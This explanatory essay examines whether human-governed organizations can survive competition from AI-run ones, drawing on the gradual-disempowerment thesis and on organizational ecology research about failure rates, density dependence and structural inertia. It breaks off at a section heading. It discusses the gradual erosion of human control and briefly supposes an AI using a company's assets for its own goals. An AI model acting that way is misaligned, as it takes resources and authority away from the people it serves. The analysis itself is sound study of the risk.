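# Whether human-governed organizations can adapt fast enough to survive competition from AI-run ones

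## The claim that AI-run organizations will displace human-governed ones

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step. Unlike the better-known scenarios of AI risk, it doesn't require an AI system to seize power abruptly or a person to use one as a weapon. Part of the case for expecting it is the prediction that AI-run organizations, in which AI systems make most operating and managerial decisions, will outcompete human-governed ones, in which people still make the main decisions. If the prediction holds, a company that chooses to keep people in charge will lose its customers to a rival that doesn't. If it holds only in some industries, or only over several decades, people have more places or more time in which to keep control.

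Sociologists and economists have studied how organizations compete, change and fail for about half a century, and much of what they found bears on the prediction. Whether an organization survives is a separate question from whether people still govern it, because a bank could outlive all its competitors and end up with no person making any important decisions.

### Why human influence depends on human work

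Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what keeps economies, states and cultures serving human wants fairly well, though far from perfectly. Part of the answer is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The rest is that economies and states need people to do the work and the thinking, which restrains them even when nobody is trying to influence them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate influence, and think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

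Their economic example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, logistics workers and baristas all work for their own reasons, and the customer has money mainly from doing useful work too. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP. Payments to labor are about 60%, and have been for over a century. If AI takes over the labor, money stops going mainly to workers, and producers no longer have to make what workers want to buy.

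Households might still live comfortably on redistributed income or on capital they own. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people stay well off while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities, for instance because AI-driven activity bids up the price of land, energy and raw materials. By a parallel argument, governments would have less reason to represent citizens if their revenue came from taxes on AI profits. The loss of human influence in one system also spreads to the others, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on political efforts to protect the practice.

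AI-run organizations can begin to displace human-governed ones only if organizations replace people with AI, from the warehouse to the boardroom, and continue after the drawbacks become clear. Competition is supposed to make them do this.

### The competitive step

Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers at all levels will soon feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." If organizations could resist without being displaced, each could avoid disempowerment by keeping humans involved.

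*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes four economic incentives to replace people with AI. The most direct is competitive pressure. The paper argues that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, so companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede control. The second is scalability. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power and run it around the clock, which draws investors toward businesses that depend less on people. The third is a gap in governance. Employers of people must respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while few equivalent requirements apply to AI. The fourth is what the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment. Once firms and individuals foresee that AI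 will take over a task, they stop investing in human skill at it, and the resulting shortage of skill makes automation even more attractive.

Of these incentives, only competitive pressure implies that human authority is itself a handicap. Copyable labor, light regulation and dwindling human skill are reasons to use AI, and a human-governed firm can respond by buying the same AI as its rivals while keeping its managers. Anticipatory disinvestment gives the competitive argument some indirect support, since a firm that trains no loan officers will eventually employ nobody able to check an AI's lending decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues base their claim that human authority is a handicap on a forecast about future systems, not on examples of firms that kept human oversight and lost to firms that dropped it.

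*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contains a second version of the step, based on speed. Once AI-managed operations set the pace of a market, competitors need more AI just to keep up, and each further delegation looks sensible because it saves time or money. Eventually nobody can remove the AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. In this version, human authority is a handicap specifically because people are slow. The size of the handicap must vary with the business, and it is presumably greater in securities trading than in building bridges.

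The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the view, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that people will control AI systems because they own them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz makes explicit an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues had left unstated: owners will set their AI systems to act autonomously because that is more efficient, and owners who refuse will lose to those who agree. This could happen even if the systems never disobeyed or misunderstood an instruction. The argument shows that people can own AI systems without controlling them. However, it assumes that owners who keep control will be outcompeted, so it cannot independently support that claim.

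*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form, the "A-corp", for companies that AI systems run and people own. It answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote for representatives and regulate AI. It adds that owners have no natural inclination to let a company's assets serve an AI's private goals, but concedes that the owner of a thriving A-corp might rationally let the AI use some assets for its own ends, as a kind of salary. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect the vote to lose force once the state no longer needs the voters' work. The disagreement is partly about whether people will regulate AI while they still have leverage.

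### What the step requires

Competition will remove people from authority only if AI-run organizations gain a lasting advantage, human-governed organizations can't close the gap before they lose their markets, and nothing protects them from competition in the meantime. The prediction fails in any industry where one of these conditions isn't met.

Doubts about a lasting advantage begin with the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption that they share. A long plateau would let slower organizations catch up. Even without one, an AI that beats people one at a time does not necessarily make for a better organization, as Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show with a small model economy. Each worker in it has a score *a* for coding and a score *b* for writing. A firm's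 competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores,

2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*),

which punishes weakness at either task. A coder with scores of 9 and 1 has a competence of only 1.8 when working alone, and so does a writer with 1 and 9. Put the two together and the averages become 5 and 5, for a competence of 5. Copies of a single AI model cannot gain in this way, because they all share the same weak spots. In the model, an AI that merely matches the average person working alone pushes wages down but leaves all fourteen people in work.

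Firms also need coordination, which in the model decides how large they can usefully grow. If *c* is the average coordination score of a firm's members, output per worker peaks at a size of

1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1.

The best size is six at a score of 0.75 and about 57 at 0.97, and the limit disappears as the score approaches 1. An AI that passed this threshold could support firms too large for any human management to hold together. Imas and colleagues judge that current AI models still coordinate fairly poorly, and they give this as one reason why rapid gains in capability have so far changed the economy rather little.

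Whether human-governed organizations can catch up with AI-run ones in time depends on how fast they change and how fast they lose customers and money. Organizations tend to change their core features more slowly than their surroundings change, a tendency called structural inertia. A small cost disadvantage leaves a firm years to respond, but a very large one may leave it months. Licensing and liability law, customers who prefer to deal with people, and markets too small to reward a giant competitor can shelter human-governed organizations from competition.

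### One lender, from human-governed to AI-run

The management work *AI is the Strategy* (2025) describes "autonomous business models" that carry out a company's business logic without constant human control. Its example is a new financial firm that competes with a traditional bank by speeding up loan decisions. Lending is a convenient example because its main decisions are easy to list.

Suppose a company lends to small businesses. At first, its loan officers use AI to summarize applications but decide each one themselves. Later, the AI approves every loan below $50,000, while officers handle the larger loans and hear appeals. The company is still human-governed, regardless of how much AI it uses, because people make its main decisions and can reverse the ones machines make.

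Next the AI takes over the larger loans, sets interest rates and divides the budget among regions. A credit committee of five people still meets every month with full legal power to overrule it, but the committee receives only a summary of 40,000 decisions, has no staff who could rework any of them, and has not reversed one in a year. This case is hard to classify because the AI makes most of the decisions, but the committee keeps the legal power to reverse them, even though it has little practical ability to do so. If the AI then also chooses which markets to enter and which managers to dismiss, the lender is clearly AI-run, even if the same families own all the shares, because the definition does not depend on ownership.

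Real companies can be hard to classify as human-governed or AI-run. *AI is the Strategy* gives the example of Swan AI, whose founders lead by shaping the learning objectives of their systems. That is an important human decision, but whether Swan AI counts as human-governed also depends on what else the founders decide and whether they could undo what the systems have done.

### Adaptation, selection and coexistence

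A market full of lenders can move toward AI in more than one way. The terms for describing these ways come from organizational ecology, the study of how populations of organizations change as their members are founded, grow, change and fail. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman launched the field in 1977 with *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, which borrowed models from biology and shifted attention from single organizations to whole populations. *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) describes a population as a set of organizations that make similar products, use similar resources and have similar identities.

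The members of a population share an organizational form, a type of organization defined by its goals, authority structure, core technology and market strategy. Hannan and Freeman proposed roughly this list in 1984 as the core of any organization. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll later called the restriction to four fixed features unfounded, partly because researchers had counted so many other features as core. The list still works as a rough test. A lender that passes from human governance to AI changes its authority structure and its technology, even if it keeps making the same loans to the same customers.

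Adaptation is change in a population because existing organizations alter themselves, as when the old lenders adopt AI. They may stay human-governed, or they may become AI-run, so that the company survives but humans lose authority over it. Selection is change because some organizations fail or shrink while others are founded or grow. It could transform the lending industry in twenty years even if no lender learned anything. George (2002), in *Why Do Some Companies Thrive While Others Fail?*, gives the example of Bethlehem and U.S. Steel, which lost out to mini-mills such as Nucor. Under coexistence, human-governed and AI-run organizations both persist, usually in different parts of the market. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, review one mechanism for this, called resource partitioning, in which specialists can thrive at the edges of a market when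 a few large generalists dominate its center.

Imas and colleagues' model produces all of these outcomes. In one run, a firm that mixes people with AI gradually cuts its specialists as the AI's task scores rise from 3 to about 3.3, and ends with no people. In another, the AI's task scores stay at 4 while its coordination improves. Little changes until the coordination score nears 0.85, when AI-only production becomes cheaper than human-only production, the human-only firms vanish, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. Coexistence arises when the AI's coordination score passes 1 but its task skills do not exceed those of the best people. A single giant AI firm then takes the large market, while human-only and mixed firms share a small one.

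Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. The coexistence result assumes that people will work for as little as a quarter of what it costs to run one AI copy, whereas the two displacement runs assume that the lowest wage people will accept equals that cost. Firms in the model also reorganize without delay or expense, so it cannot show whether a human-governed firm would adapt in time. The model represents who does the work but not who holds authority, so a firm staffed entirely by AI copies would look the same in it whether or not a human owner regularly overruled them.

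Organizational ecologists hold that populations of organizations usually change more through selection than through adaptation. *Research*, Hannan's summary of the field, attributes this to strong inertia in core features, which "makes selection a prime motor of population change." The 1977 paper offered no data for this, as AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations* notes, and it acknowledged that organizations, unlike most organisms, can learn. The evidence came later, from long histories of car makers, banks, newspapers, labor unions, restaurants and other populations.

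Much of that evidence consists of hazard rates, which measure the chance per year that a surviving organization will fail. If the rate stays at 10%, about 35 of every 100 organizations remain after ten years (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Because the rate counts only organizations that have survived so far, researchers can use it to compare old firms with young ones, or firms that have just reorganized with firms that have not. Comparing the rates of human-governed and AI-run firms in the same market would also test the competitive step directly. A lender that stays in business by handing its decisions to AI would not count as a failure, which is one reason to keep survival and human governance separate. Records of firms run by people can show how quickly human-governed organizations fail and change under pressure, but they are a weaker guide to AI-run rivals, because no earlier competitor could copy its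 decision-makers for the price of computing power.

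## How often organizations fail, and how populations of them turn over

Many businesses disappear even in ordinary times, and any losses to AI-run rivals would add to that number. How fast ordinary turnover can change a population of organizations depends on whether one counts the organizations or the jobs in them.

### Listed companies

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues used Compustat, a database of financial reports, to follow 26,561 companies that traded publicly in North America at some time between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales to the database and as dead in the year it stopped. A firm founded in 1920 that went public in 1960 would therefore be age zero in 1960.

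Nearly 6,900 companies were already in the data in 1950 or still there in 2009, so their full lifespans are unknown. Leaving them out makes lifespans look too short. Daepp and colleagues found a half-life, the time in which half of a group disappears, of 7.0 years when they used only companies that appeared and disappeared within the period. The Kaplan–Meier method also includes companies with incomplete lifespans, counting each one for as long as the data cover it. It calculates the share of companies present at each age that survive another year, then multiplies these shares together. This gave a half-life of 10.5 years, and two other methods that include incomplete lifespans gave 10.8 and 11.9. Because of a flaw in the older records, the database shows almost no companies disappearing before 1970, but starting the analysis in 1975 changed the half-lives by less than two years.

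Daepp and colleagues found that the hazard rate hardly depends on how long a company has been in the data, and that the half-life is about a decade in every business sector. With a constant hazard λ, the share still listed after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). A half-life of 10.5 years then means

λ = ln 2 / 10.5 ≈ 0.066,

or about 6.6% a year, which leaves 14% of companies after 30 years. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) describes a British study with a similar result. Of 1,513 UK companies, 19 survived the 70 years from 1948, which works out at 6.3% a year.

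The constant rate does not fit very long-lived companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies followed it, none would reach the age of 200, yet several companies in Japan and Europe have done so. In their best-fitting curve, 7.5% of companies never disappear, and about 18% survive for 30 years.

Only 8% of these exits were recorded as bankruptcies (4.5%) or liquidations (3.5%), while 45% were mergers and acquisitions. That puts a listed company's yearly risk of bankruptcy or liquidation at about 0.5%. The true failure rate must be higher, because struggling companies often sell themselves to stronger ones, and the database lists the cause of 28% of exits as "other". Still, an acquired company's factories, staff and customers usually pass to another company, which may be human-governed or AI-run.

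### New businesses and their jobs

Most businesses never list on a stock exchange. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) covers 9.5 million private establishments, usually single locations such as a shop or a factory. It counts an establishment as dead after four consecutive quarters without employees. It also tries to link records across changes of ownership, so a shop that only gets a new owner should not count as dead. In the first quarter of 2025, 284,000 establishments died, or 3% of the total. They had employed fewer than three people each on average, and their 809,000 jobs were only about 0.6% of private employment.

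New businesses are much less likely to survive than listed companies. Sherwood News (2025), using Bureau of Labor Statistics data, reported that 51.6% of businesses founded in March 2019 were still operating five years later, and that about a fifth of new businesses reach 20 years and 13% reach 30. The ten-year figure in the table comes from the Bureau's *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). The hazards are approximate because the rows mix businesses founded in different years.

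| Years since start | New US businesses still operating | Average yearly hazard since the row above | Listed companies remaining, at a constant 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 13% | 72% |
| 10 | 35% | 8% | 52% |
| 20 | 20% | 6% | 27% |
| 30 | 13% | 4% | 14% |

Businesses that survive tend to grow. Of roughly 569,000 establishments that opened in the year to March 1994, 18% were still open in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*. But the average survivor had grown from 9.1 workers in 1995 to 22.7, and together the survivors employed 56% as many people as the whole group had at the start. Counting only closures would therefore greatly overestimate how much of the economy had moved to other businesses.

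### Whether failure depends on age

Organizational ecologists call the high failure rate of young organizations the liability of newness. According to Singh and Lumsden, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that young organizations fail more often because their members have to learn unfamiliar roles and get used to working together while winning customers away from competitors those customers already know. A 1983 study by John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan examined organizations' death rates by age, and most of the evidence that Singh and Lumsden reviewed supports the liability of newness.

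Size, rather than age, may explain part of the pattern, because new organizations are mostly small, and small ones have more trouble raising capital and recruiting staff. The average failure rate also falls over time in a group that mixes strong and weak organizations, because the weak ones tend to fail first. Suppose half of a group has a constant 20% chance of failing each year and the other half 4%, for an average of 12%. After ten years most of the weak half has gone and the average among the survivors is below 7%, although no organization has become safer. Hannan allowed for hidden differences of this kind in 1988 and still found that failure rates declined with age.

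Fewer listed companies disappear in their first years than a constant hazard would predict. Daepp and colleagues connect this with the liability of adolescence, which Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler had found among West German businesses. A firm can live on its starting capital for a while, and a company that has just sold shares to the public has plenty, but the risk of failure grows as the money runs out.

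Old organizations may become fragile again, either because they accumulate rules and rigid relationships (senescence) or because the world moves away from what they do well (obsolescence). Barron, West and Hannan (1994), in *A Time to Grow and a Time to Die*, studied New York City credit unions from 1914 to 1990. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos, in *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age-Dependence in Organizational Life Chances*, cite that study among the best evidence against the assumption that performance keeps improving with age. In their theory, a product's appeal equals its fit with customers' tastes multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1, which rises as experience makes the organization better at serving its customers. But older organizations change their products more slowly, so when tastes drift, the fit worsens until the loss outweighs the benefit of experience. For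 example, a lender could get better at serving people in its branches while its customers stopped visiting branches. Le Mens and colleagues tested the theory on American microbreweries and brewpubs, and found obsolescence among the brewpubs.

As they mature, organizations can benefit from experience but also suffer from old age. *Paradise Lost* found both effects in American communes from 1609 to 1965. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) found, in groups of more than 500,000 start-ups, that mortality falls for the first 20 or 30 years and then begins to rise.

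These results conflict less than they seem to with the constant hazard of listed companies, because the hazard drops most steeply in a business's first decade and many companies are past that decade when they list. Age is therefore a poor guide to whether an established company will survive. An AI-run start-up would face the early hazard like any other new business. If half of AI-run start-ups failed within five years, their failure rate would be about the same as that of ordinary start-ups.

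### Density dependence and the trouble with being rare

An AI-run start-up would also belong to a new organizational form, and new forms face added difficulties. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, reviews the standard model of these difficulties, density dependence. The model relates failure to density, the number *N* of organizations that share a form.

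When *N* is small, people do not yet take the form for granted. Investors are wary, suppliers and customers need educating, suitable employees are hard to find, and rules that hinder the form may have to change. Each additional organization makes the form more familiar, which lowers the hazard for all of them. This benefit shrinks as *N* grows, because most people already accept the form. Competition, however, grows faster as *N* rises. Among *N* organizations there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs that might compete for the same customers, staff or capital, so 10 organizations make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. At some point the extra competition outweighs the extra acceptance, and the hazard starts to rise.

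Researchers often write the hazard as

*h*(*N*) = *h*₀ exp(*aN* + *bN*²), with *a* negative and *b* positive,

where *h*₀ is the hazard when the form has hardly any members. The negative *a* represents growing acceptance and the positive *b* represents competition. The hazard is lowest at *N* = −*a*/(2*b*). With the invented values *h*₀ = 20%, *a* = −0.01 and *b* = 0.00002, it falls to 13% at 50 organizations and to just under 6% at 250, then climbs back to 20% at 500. Founding rates follow the opposite curve, rising while acceptance spreads and falling once the market is crowded. Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, found a curved relationship of this sort between density and the founding of US national labor unions from 1836 to 1985.

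Carroll, who helped develop the model, reports that the overwhelming majority of tests support it, and blames most exceptions on data that leave out a population's early years. Singh and Lumsden were less satisfied. Studies of telephone companies included some early history but found only competition, and results can change with the statistical details. *Organizational Form Emergence*, a meta-analysis, found that density helps a new form on average, but that the size of the effect varies greatly between populations. Researchers also usually infer acceptance from the shape of the curve, because they can't measure what people took for granted a century ago. The basic model also cannot explain steep late declines, such as the fall in the number of US car makers from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945.

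If the model applies to AI-run organizations, they are now at the stage where survival is hard, because they are few and many people distrust them. That would give human-governed organizations some time, but early failures of AI-run ones would be a poor guide to the later outcome. Carroll notes that Buick, Olds and Packard began so small that a researcher who excluded firms making fewer than ten cars a year would have missed them. The Williamson Motor Car Company had $100,000 of capital in 1907, a large sum then, but never produced a car.

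This protection may be weaker for AI-run organizations than it was for earlier forms. Carroll and Hannan argued that acceptance crosses borders more easily than competition does. European car makers, for example, benefited when people in other countries got used to cars. If AI-run lenders became ordinary in one country, such lenders might find it easier to start in the next. The basic model also counts each organization as one, whatever its size, so a single AI-run company could take most of a market while *N* stayed at 1. Distrust should also hinder new AI-run organizations more than existing organizations that convert to AI control. A bank that gradually hands its decisions to AI keeps its license, name and depositors, and its customers may not notice the change.

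### Productivity growth from replacement and from improvement

Failure rates don't show how much an industry's progress depends on replacing its members. Economists estimate this by treating the productivity of an industry, *P*, as the average of its plants' productivities, *p*, weighted by each plant's share of output, *s*. With a subscript 0 for the starting year, the change in *P* splits into

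Δ*P* = Σ *s*₀Δ*p* + Σ (*p*₀ − *P*₀)Δ*s* + Σ Δ*p*Δ*s* + net entry.

For plants that survive, the three sums measure improvement inside plants, the movement of output toward plants that were already productive, and the extra effect when a plant both improves and gains share of output. Net entry is the gain from opening plants that are more productive than the industry's starting average and closing plants that are less productive.

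Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied this to US manufacturing between 1977 and 1987, when output relative to all inputs grew by about 10%. Improvement inside surviving plants accounted for 48% of that growth, movement toward productive plants for −8%, the combined effect of the two for 34%, and net entry for 26%. When they weighted plants by their average share over the decade instead of their starting share, the contribution from improvement inside plants rose to 65%, while that from net entry was almost unchanged at 25%. Net entry accounted for about 30% of labor productivity growth.

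Foster and colleagues attribute 93% of the growth in steel mills' labor productivity over that decade to improvement inside plants that survived, even though the rise of the mini-mills is a textbook example of selection. Many of these plants survived with far fewer people. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985.

In US retail, by contrast, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all labor productivity growth in the 1990s came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones. Much of this was national chains opening branches while independent shops closed. Those branches belonged to existing companies, so the result overstates how much new organizations contributed to the growth.

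How much replacement contributes to productivity growth also depends on economic conditions. In US manufacturing it contributed more in downturns, but *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2020) found that in Chile and Korea entry and exit accounted for more of productivity growth when the economy was growing fast. The benefits can also take time to appear. Using newer data on US manufacturing, Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2022) found that a rise in entry at first accompanies wider productivity gaps between producers and slower overall growth. If AI-run firms entered a market in large numbers, growth there might likewise be disappointing for a few years.

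Hannan's view that selection is the main driver of change therefore fits retail better than manufacturing, where existing plants accounted for much of the improvement in productivity. But a plant can become more productive without changing its authority structure, so the manufacturing figures don't prove that organizations can easily change their core features. A plant that passed to AI management would count as a survivor in those figures.

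### What ordinary turnover can do by itself

If every new organization from now on were AI-run, no existing one converted, and both kinds failed at today's rates, 48% of human-governed listed companies would be gone after ten years and 86% after thirty. These figures count every acquisition as a loss. If only bankruptcies and liquidations counted, about 85% would remain after thirty years.

Measured by jobs, the change would be slower than the 86% suggests. Foster and colleagues report that plants less than ten years old held 26% of US manufacturing jobs in 1987. If new plants took 26% of older plants' jobs every decade, plants opened over thirty years would hold about 59% of jobs by the end. Across the whole private economy, establishments at least 25 years old held 43.9% of jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *43.9 percent of private employment in business establishments*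 (2019). Younger establishments, including new branches of old companies, held the other 56%.

People will presumably go on founding human-governed organizations as well. If a constant share *q* of new organizations is AI-run, both kinds fail at the same rate λ, and the total number stays the same, then the AI-run share after *t* years is

*q*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)).

With *q* at 20% and λ at 6.6%, the AI-run share reaches 17% after thirty years and cannot exceed 20% unless AI-run organizations fail less often than human-governed ones, grow faster, or attract a rising share of founders. Converting existing organizations has no such ceiling, because all of them could become AI-run without any failing.

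## Structural inertia: what happens when organizations change their core

A human-governed company can respond to AI-run rivals by adopting AI while people keep authority, or by becoming AI-run itself. Either response alters features that organizations seldom change. In 1984, Hannan and Freeman proposed what sociologists call structural inertia theory to explain why these changes are rare, and argued that organizations that make them are more likely to fail. If they are right, human-governed organizations may have to choose between keeping methods that no longer work and attempting a change that could destroy them.

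### Why dependable organizations resist change

Hannan and Freeman's argument starts from what formal organizations do better than looser groups of people. They reliably deliver what they promised, on time and at the promised quality. They can also account for their actions by documenting how they used their resources and which rules led to a decision.

In *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, Kelly and Amburgey (1991) illustrate the value of reliability with Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service. On June 12, 1961, it brought out an extra aircraft for one passenger because the scheduled flight was full, and the publicity more than repaid the loss. Accountability matters most where mistakes are dangerous. Patients want a licensed doctor who follows accepted procedures, and a hospital that can prove its doctors did so has a stronger case in court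 even if the patient doesn't recover.

An organization has to work much the same way tomorrow as it did today to be reliable and accountable, so it formalizes its goals and standardizes its routines. A lender, for instance, gives all its loan officers the same checklist so that any two of them would decide an application alike and an auditor could reconstruct the decision a year later. But the checklist soon becomes hard to change because officers have trained on it, managers run departments that exist because of it, and people defend arrangements that protect their positions.

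In this theory, customers and investors favor dependable organizations, so those with reproducible structures survive more often. Selection therefore gradually fills populations with organizations that resist change. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) formalizes this argument and proves that median inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations enter. It rises faster where the parts of an organization depend on each other in intricate ways and members cannot see those connections clearly. This result is a theorem, so its reliability depends on its assumptions.

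The weakest step in the argument is the inference that reliable organizations are rigid. An airline can replace its whole fleet and still fly on time. Eastern kept its promise by holding aircraft in reserve, so its reliability came more from spare capacity than from fixed routine.

### Core and periphery, absolute and relative speed

The theory applies mainly to an organization's core, which consists of its goals, authority, technology and market strategy. Peripheral features protect the core from shocks or widen the organization's connections, for example through joint ventures, shared board members or mergers with firms in the same business. Hannan and Freeman expected peripheral changes to be easier and to have little effect on the risk of failure. They wrote that core changes are "both rare and costly." For a lender, buying a similar lender is a peripheral change, while replacing its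 credit committee with an AI system is a core change.

Researchers don't always agree on which changes are core and which are peripheral. Kelly and Amburgey treat replacing a chief executive as peripheral, and cite a study of voluntary organizations in Toronto in which it was associated with a lower risk of failure. Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, treat it as a core change and find that it reduces growth. Each result fits the theory under its own classification, so neither is a strong test of the theory.

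Hannan and Freeman define inertia relative to the pace of the environment, so an organization can change and still be inert. Suppose a lender needs four years to rebuild its business around a new technology. If such technologies arrive every twenty years, it has plenty of time. If they arrive every two years, two more will have arrived by the time it finishes rebuilding around the first. The lender changes at the same speed in both cases, but its inertia is much higher in the second. Human-governed organizations could therefore fail to adapt fast enough without slowing down, because AI-run rivals had sped up the market.

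Relative inertia is difficult to measure because it depends on how fast both the organization and its environment change. Kelly and Amburgey acknowledge this and study the effects of a single legal change instead. Most tests of the theory measure how often organizations change their core and whether they fail more often afterward.

### Disruption now, better fit later

Changing an organization can affect its survival in two ways. The process effect is the disruption caused by the change itself, as staff learn new jobs, old routines stop working before new ones start, and customers notice the mistakes. The content effect comes from the difference between the old arrangement and the new one, and is favorable if the new one suits the environment better.

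Suppose that a lender that keeps its old methods has a hazard of 10% a year. If it reorganizes, its hazard is 20% for three years and 5% from then on. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the share of such lenders that survive is e^(−*H*). After *t* years, with *t* at least 3,

*H*(stay) = 0.10*t* and *H*(change) = 0.60 + 0.05(*t* − 3).

The two are equal after nine years. The last column of the table shows what happens if market conditions become less favorable to the old methods and the hazard of staying rises to 25%.

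| Years | Survivors if they stay, at 10% | Survivors if they change | Survivors if they stay, at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 55% | 47% |
| 9 | 41% | 41% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 23% | 1% |

At 25%, changing is safer from the start. More generally, if disruption brings a hazard *d* for *T* years and then a hazard *c*, and staying has a hazard *s* somewhere between them, the cumulative hazards cross after

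*T*(*d* − *c*) / (*s* − *c*) years.

Cutting the disruption from three years to two would move the crossing from nine years to six. Raising the hazard of staying from 10% to 15% instead would move it from nine years to four and a half.

The same reorganization can thus be reckless in a calm market and prudent in a collapsing one, so a finding that change was dangerous in one industry may not apply to another. Managers' time horizons matter too. In the calm market, 45% of the lenders that change are gone after three years, against 26% of those that don't. An executive on a three-year contract therefore has a good reason to leave things alone, even though changing is safer over twenty years.

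These results depend heavily on how long the disruption lasts. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, argue that an organization busy reorganizing misses opportunities. They derive that changes more significant to an organization's structure and culture do more harm, and that the chance of dying rises the longer the reorganization lasts. In the example, hazards of 15%, 20% and 25% in successive years would add up to the same total as a steady 20%, but each further year of delay would be more dangerous than the last. Delay is likely when one change forces others. If a lender lets AI approve small loans, it may also have to redesign appeals, retrain its officers and rewrite the records it keeps for auditors.

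### Newspapers, airlines and mortgage lenders

To separate disruption from better fit, researchers usually add two variables to a model of the failure rate. One indicates whether the organization has changed, and the other measures the time since the change. Under the theory, the failure rate should jump at the change and may decline afterward.

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett found this pattern in 1993 in the records of 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years. A change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failure, but the added risk faded with time. The change also made another of the same type more likely for a while, a tendency called momentum. These effects depended on when in its life a newspaper changed. The long record is a strength because it includes newspapers that changed, recovered, and failed decades later.

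Two years earlier, Kelly and Amburgey had found no such danger among US airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline entry, exit and prices from 1938 until deregulation took effect on October 24, 1978. Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985 and recorded four kinds of change in market strategy: adding products (such as carrying mail as well as passengers), cutting back to a single product, buying into other businesses, and selling them off. They counted 89 such changes and 62 failures.

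In the table, a positive number means a higher rate and a negative number a lower one. Standard errors are in parentheses, and an estimate less than about twice the size of its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Change in strategy | Changes recorded | Effect of deregulation on the rate of such changes | Effect of such changes on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting back to one product | 20 | −0.21 (0.58) | −0.17 (0.31) |
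| Adding products | 25 | −0.74 (0.67) | 0.26 (0.36) |
| Selling off other businesses | 10 | −3.15 (0.91) | 0.72 (0.56) |
| Buying into other businesses | 34 | −2.10 (0.46) | −0.50 (0.43) |

None of the effects on failure differs clearly from zero, and Kelly and Amburgey conclude that changing strategy was unrelated to survival. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial danger. A coefficient of 0.72 corresponds to roughly a doubled failure rate, and ten sales are too few to distinguish that from no effect. The model also used the total number of changes an airline had ever made, so a change from last month counted the same as one from fifteen years ago. If disruption fades, as it did among the Finnish newspapers, this total will mostly miss it. Kelly and Amburgey suggest another explanation, that airlines which changed repeatedly developed routines for doing so.

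After deregulation, airlines bought and sold other businesses less often than before. Kelly and Amburgey count this against the theory, which they take to predict more core change when the environment shifts. But failing to respond to an upheaval is also close to what Hannan and Freeman meant by inertia, so the result could support either side. The airlines also did respond in ways that the four measures didn't capture, by building hub-and-spoke networks and introducing frequent-flyer programs, complicated fares and separate pay scales for new staff. An airline that rebuilt all its routes around a hub but kept the same products and bought no subsidiaries would show no change in these data.

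Accounts of Heather Haveman's study of California's savings and loan associations disagree on whether changing core features raised their risk of failure. Many of these mortgage lenders had financed long fixed-rate loans with short-term deposits, which became ruinous when interest rates soared around 1980. Kelly and Amburgey, citing a draft from 1990, report that three kinds of change raised the risk of failure and five made no difference, but Beck and colleagues list the version published in 1992 among the studies in which change did not raise mortality. The published version deserves more weight. A finding of no added risk would also fit the worked example, because these associations were closer to the lender with a 25% hazard than to the one with 10%.

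Results from other industries are just as mixed. According to Beck and colleagues, studies of American bicycle makers and of women's and minority organizations confirmed that change is harmful in the short term, while studies of wineries and car makers found the opposite. Among the Toronto voluntary organizations, changing sponsor or service area raised the risk of failure, but changing goals or structure did not. Differences in how hostile the environments were could explain some of this disagreement, and flaws in the statistics could explain more.

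### Firms that change are different to begin with

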